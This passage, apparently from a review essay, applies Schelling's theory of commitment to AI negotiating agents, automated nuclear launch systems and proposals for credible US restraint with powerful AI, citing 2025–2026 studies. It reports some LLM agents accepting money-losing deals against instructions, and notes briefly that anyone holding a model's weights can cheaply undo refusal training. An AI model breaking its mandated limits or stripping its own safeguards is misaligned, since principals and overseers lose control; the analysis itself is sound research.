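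Software could in principle solve the visibility problem completely. Game theorists study this case as program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code, and the programs then play the game without further instructions. They are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

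Suppose the buyer and the owner of Schelling's house both submit the same program, which trades at $17,500 if the other program is identical and otherwise refuses to trade. The sale goes ahead at $17,500. Either of them would lose the sale by submitting a different program, so neither has a reason to change. As with public contracts, the same is true of other prices, and Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. The buyer gets Schelling's advantage only by fixing a program that the owner reads before responding.

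Language models are a long way from this ideal. Even someone who has read a model's prompt can't reliably work out from its billions of parameters how it will respond to every offer, and it may respond differently to the same offer twice. The other side would also need proof that the code it has read is the code that is running. A short conventional program that checks each price against a limit is much easier to verify than the model that negotiates.

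### Whether AI agents keep to their limits

A direct test of Schelling's claim would give a buyer's agent a $16,000 limit and vary whether the seller's agent can verify it and whether the buyer can change it during the talks. No experiment with AI negotiators from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied either condition. Researchers have mostly varied the mandate's content. Imas and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that different people wrote for the same model, and Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition with 182,812 negotiations and prompts from 286 people. Both found that the prompt strongly influenced the result. The newer experiments do provide evidence on the more basic question of whether an agent will obey a limit at all.

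Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller's goods cost 30 each to produce, and the buyer could resell them at 60. If the two didn't agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, both got nothing. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible gain, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

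Every agent's prompt included an instruction to reject any deal that would lose it money. When each model bargained with its own copy, the three flagship models never broke this rule, and the mid-tier models broke it in 0.6% of negotiations. In the lowest tier, one side accepted a losing deal in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest models in the test and the only two that don't reason at length before answering. It was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reasoning model in that tier. In 1,440 further negotiations between flagships from different companies, three deals lost money for one side, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

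Of the 138 bad deals in the main set, 109 involved a buyer paying more than the goods would be expected to earn. Estimating those earnings requires a forecast of uncertain demand, and Liang and Xu can't separate bad arithmetic from disobedience. They argue that the distinction doesn't matter to a firm that has lost money, but it affects what the result implies about price ceilings, because checking a price against a ceiling of $16,000 needs no forecast. Even weak models might keep to a plain ceiling more reliably than these figures suggest.

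In another respect the test was too easy, because a rule against losing money serves the agent's general aim of making money. Schelling's limit requires a delegate to refuse deals that would benefit the principal, such as buying a house worth $20,000 for $17,000. An agent that knows the house's value and hears a good argument for paying a little more has a reason to give way that Liang and Xu's agents never had. No one instructed the opposing agents to talk them out of the rule, either. The flagship models' nearly perfect record is good evidence that they can avoid losses in ordinary bargaining, but much weaker evidence that they would hold to a strategic limit under pressure.

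### An agent more patient than its principal

Liang and Xu also varied each agent's patience by telling it what fraction of a deal's value would remain after each extra round. At a setting of 0.9, for example, a deal keeps 90% of its value. The more patient side loses less by waiting, so it should get more. In equilibrium, a buyer at 0.4 facing a seller at 0.9 would get about 13% of the gain, and a buyer at 0.9 facing a seller at 0.4 would get about 91%. The AI buyers got 40.2% and 70.9%. Patience helped, but like the human players in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, the agents stayed much closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

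The principal can set the agent's patience regardless of what delay really costs, much as Schelling's motorist hands a claim to an insurance company with more reason to fight. When the seller's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best on average with the agent set to 0.9. Buyers had no such simple rule. When their true patience was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more for them with a less patient setting, which suggests that a tougher delegate does not always help.

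Both agents always knew both settings and had no reason to doubt them. The experiment therefore assumed the visibility that Schelling thought hard to achieve. Liang and Xu note that nobody has tested what happens when one side's patience is hidden.

The choice of model also affected the split. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. An opponent who could confirm which model it faced would have some idea of how much that model was likely to concede. But a tendency to hold out is weaker than a commitment, since the principal can change the prompt or switch models.

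### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People who can use an AI delegate often prefer to stay in control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people each played three games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They could use a different kind of AI help in each game. An adviser recommended a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without letting the player veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

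When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's total gain. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gain, and groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more. The evidence for this increase is weak because the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons, and the groups without AI came from a previous experiment.

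Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the players, who often changed or ignored the AI adviser's proposals and went back to the cautious trades that people tend to make unaided. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unaltered. Trades that players proposed themselves also created more value in the delegate games than in the others, which suggests that the delegate's offers improved the bargaining for everyone.

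None of this gain came from commitment. Players could take over from the delegate on any turn, and the others couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had made an offer, so they had no reason to concede more to an AI. In earlier experiments, Domingos and colleagues (2021) found that delegating to artificial agents could increase cooperation when a group faced a shared risk. There too the benefit was better cooperation rather than the power to extract concessions that Schelling described.

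## Deterrence: delegating threats to commanders and machines

In 1954 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war on the Soviet Union. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a history of military commitments, explains why Schelling and others doubted this policy of "massive retaliation". After a small Soviet attack, a president would have to choose between abandoning the ally and inviting the destruction of the United States. If Soviet leaders expected the president to abandon the ally, the threat wouldn't deter them.

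Schelling separated threats of this kind from simple warnings. A country that would fight an invader anyway only has to make its intentions known. Carrying out massive retaliation, like carrying out Row's threat in the small game, gains the threatener nothing once the threat has failed to deter. Both sides then want a way out, and any vagueness in the threat's terms provides one. Schelling therefore advised leaving the threatener as little discretion as possible. In one of his examples, a person visibly carries explosives that will go off if anyone attacks. The explosives deter an assailant better if the carrier has no control over them.

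### Commanders and allies

Delegation can take discretion away from a leader who would probably back down. One of the delegates in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a military commander whose motives the enemy knows, would serve this purpose.

Schelling read several American policies of the 1950s in this way. The defence treaty with the Chinese Nationalist government partly shifted the decision to respond from Washington to a government whose resolve was less in doubt. Supporters of giving European governments nuclear weapons argued that, in some crises, those governments would seem more likely than the United States to retaliate. In Korea, the United States could let South Korean troops into prisoner-of-war camps so that they could release prisoners on their own. That would protect Washington from threats in the same way as a narrow mandate.

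Sharing weapons with an ally means sharing the choice of when to use them. The ally's different interests make its threat believable, but could also lead it to start a war that the United States wanted to avoid.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. But a human delegate can still decide not to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. Petrov didn't control any missiles, but his case shows why an opponent might doubt a human delegate, whose judgement protects against accidents but also makes retaliation less certain.

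### Removing the human decision

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine could make such threats more credible. They compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. An automated launch system would have a similar effect. The damage from retaliation does not affect whether it launches unless its designers program it to account for that damage, so the opponent can't hope that fear will prevent the launch.

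People would still have to design the system and switch it on, and they might keep a way to override it. A fixed rule, such as launching when sensors detect a missile, leaves the system no discretion. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that people may not understand how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. For Schelling's purpose, a crude trigger would therefore make a clearer threat than a sophisticated AI system.

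### Three tests in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin first gives a vague public warning that NATO must not attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents then read another version, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the human version, Putin makes the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system launches the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

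In September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 UK citizens for Study 1 and randomly assigned about half to each version. Making the nuclear threat explicit was enough to raise the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line from 35% to 56%, and to lower support for crossing it from 54% to 45%.

Automation added to this, with respondents putting the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher in the automated version than in the human one. In the automated version, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% in the human version. The automated threat's greater credibility accounted for over a quarter of its effect on willingness to cross the line.

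In Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, wording that favoured the hypothesis. They removed that sentence, and its counterpart in the human version, for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

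In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the weaker wording to 117 MPs, each of whom read all three versions. The averages were:

| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

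MPs thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether Putin or a machine controlled the weapon. Yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when a machine controlled it. The effect looks smaller on the full seven-point scale, where the difference was 0.18.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can reason with, so they preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented danger would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. If the second explanation is right, the machine worked less as a commitment than as the kind of excuse Schelling advised negotiators to offer an opponent who is ready to concede.

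### What accidents do to a threat

Automation also made the public more afraid of accidents. In Study 1, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO respected the red line. Their estimates were over 13 points higher when a machine controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help the threatener by making the target more willing to back down.

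Schelling's reasoning suggests that automation could weaken deterrence. He noted that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an opponent who complies. A machine that may fire by mistake weakens that promise. The MPs' answers show roughly how much safer they expected compliance to be. Under human control, respecting the line reduced the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.2 percentage points, from 38.5% to 26.3%. Under automation, the reduction was 10.9 points. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived risk by similar amounts whether the line was respected or crossed.

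On these figures, complying offered no more protection from the machine than from Putin. The comparison is only approximate, because the accident question left out deliberate attacks on a country that had complied. Fear of accidents could still help Russia if the target believed conceding would persuade Russia to switch the machine off.

### Proving that the machine is on

All respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies also confirmed that the launch system was on. The experiments therefore assumed that the delegation was visible, as Schelling's argument requires.

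A real government would struggle to provide it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is unlikely to share its launch software, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation helps a state to coerce others, a state without such a system can gain by pretending to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz think a target might still believe a government that was losing a war, or an autocrat known to distrust the army. They also argue that partial belief may be enough. But doubt would reduce the effect. If the target thought there was an even chance that the system existed, and otherwise treated the threat as one under human control, the 12.3-point increase in Study 1 would shrink to about 6.

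Schelling mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's point that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that the country isn't preparing a surprise attack. A country with a real launch machine would likewise want spies to find it. But the spies would also have to establish that the country's leaders couldn't switch the machine off, which is harder to observe than whether it is on.

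### Whether states give up the decision

*Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) disputes the idea that governments want to bind themselves in this way. Political scientists say a state ties its hands when it makes backing down impossible or very damaging to itself. Reiter argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Alliance treaties, for example, contain flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Reiter's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025) concludes that no state has given a computer the means to start a war independently of human decisions.

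Reiter thinks states avoid some of these commitments because they would work as designed and leave no way out. He also accepts that states sometimes tie their hands, though only in narrow circumstances and as loosely as they can. Delegation to human commanders isn't among the five methods he focuses on, so his evidence applies more directly to machines than to Schelling's commander.

The disputed case is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

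Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that sources disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. He writes that, in most accounts, it would alert the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order.

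These accounts differ in how much choice they leave people. An official who receives authority to launch can decline to use it, while an officer who receives an order to launch has less to decide. But both accounts keep people between the computer and the missiles, which supports Reiter's reading. Perimeter was closer to Schelling's commander than to a fully automatic doomsday machine, because it mainly changed who held the authority to launch.

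The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system was useless for coercion, just as a buyer's price limit is useless in bargaining if the seller doesn't know about it. Secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. Leaders who trusted that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to launch at the first uncertain warning, whether or not the United States knew about the system.

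Reiter's history and the British surveys are compatible. The surveys estimate how people would react to an automated threat that they believed. They can't show whether a government would make such a threat, or how a cabinet would respond in a real crisis. The historical record suggests that governments have avoided automated threats, so it contains no case for judging whether one would succeed. But Reiter's evidence makes it less realistic to assume, as the surveys do, that the automation is visible to the other side. A government that knows how reluctant leaders are to give up control has good reason to doubt a rival that announces it has done so.

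### Who might be tempted, and who has promised not to

Horowitz, who co-wrote the survey study, himself cites Reiter's argument as a reason to expect caution. He thinks the danger depends mainly on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its submarines and missiles to survive has little reason to take risks with automation. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to take them.

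Autocrats have a further motive to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers and an automated system would reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order. Unlike Schelling's leader, who delegates to give up control, an autocrat might therefore adopt such a system to keep control of the weapons.

France, Britain and the United States promised in a joint paper in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should have this control. Horowitz lists these four states as having made such statements, but does not list Russia, the threatening country in the survey.

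Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding treaty that signatories also write into their domestic law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think a formal commitment would give states more to lose by cheating. Horowitz expects the states with the least secure forces to be the least willing to sign, so an agreement might leave out the governments most likely to automate.

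### Delegation to make a promise believable

Sometimes a party needs others to believe that it will not do harm. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain from a binding promise of silence, but they may find no way to make one. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him, giving him a reason to keep quiet.

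Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a similar problem on a much larger scale. If the United States seemed likely to acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI before anyone else, rivals who feared for their survival might attack first. The United States would then benefit from a credible promise not to use its advantage to destroy them.

One of their proposals is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

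Escrow lets the host decide whether to punish, but the United States would still decide whether to attack. Escrow therefore resembles the wager in Schelling's house example more than it resembles the absent directors, and it has similar weaknesses to the wager. The forfeit may be too small because, as Patell and Guest point out, a sum that seems vast today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. The United States might also take the assets back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time to keep the host from destroying the assets. A host facing an overwhelmingly powerful United States might also prefer to make a deal, as the holder of the buyer's bet would.

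Some of Patell and Guest's other proposals are closer to delegation. Under "automatic degradation", important American assets would be automatically destroyed or locked if an American first strike were detected. That would remove the host who might make a deal. They also discuss AI systems that would refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, even if their operators asked. Such a system would be a delegate with limited authority in Schelling's sense.

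The conditions Schelling set for the directors would be very hard to meet here. Rivals would have to verify the limits of every highly capable American AI system, including any they didn't know about. They would also need to know that nobody had later removed those limits. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

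Patell and Guest also suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, which is a more familiar restriction. This would limit the executive's freedom much as Congress does in Schelling's example of tariff negotiations. They doubt any single such measure would be enough, but think several together might reassure rivals who are uncertain about American intentions.
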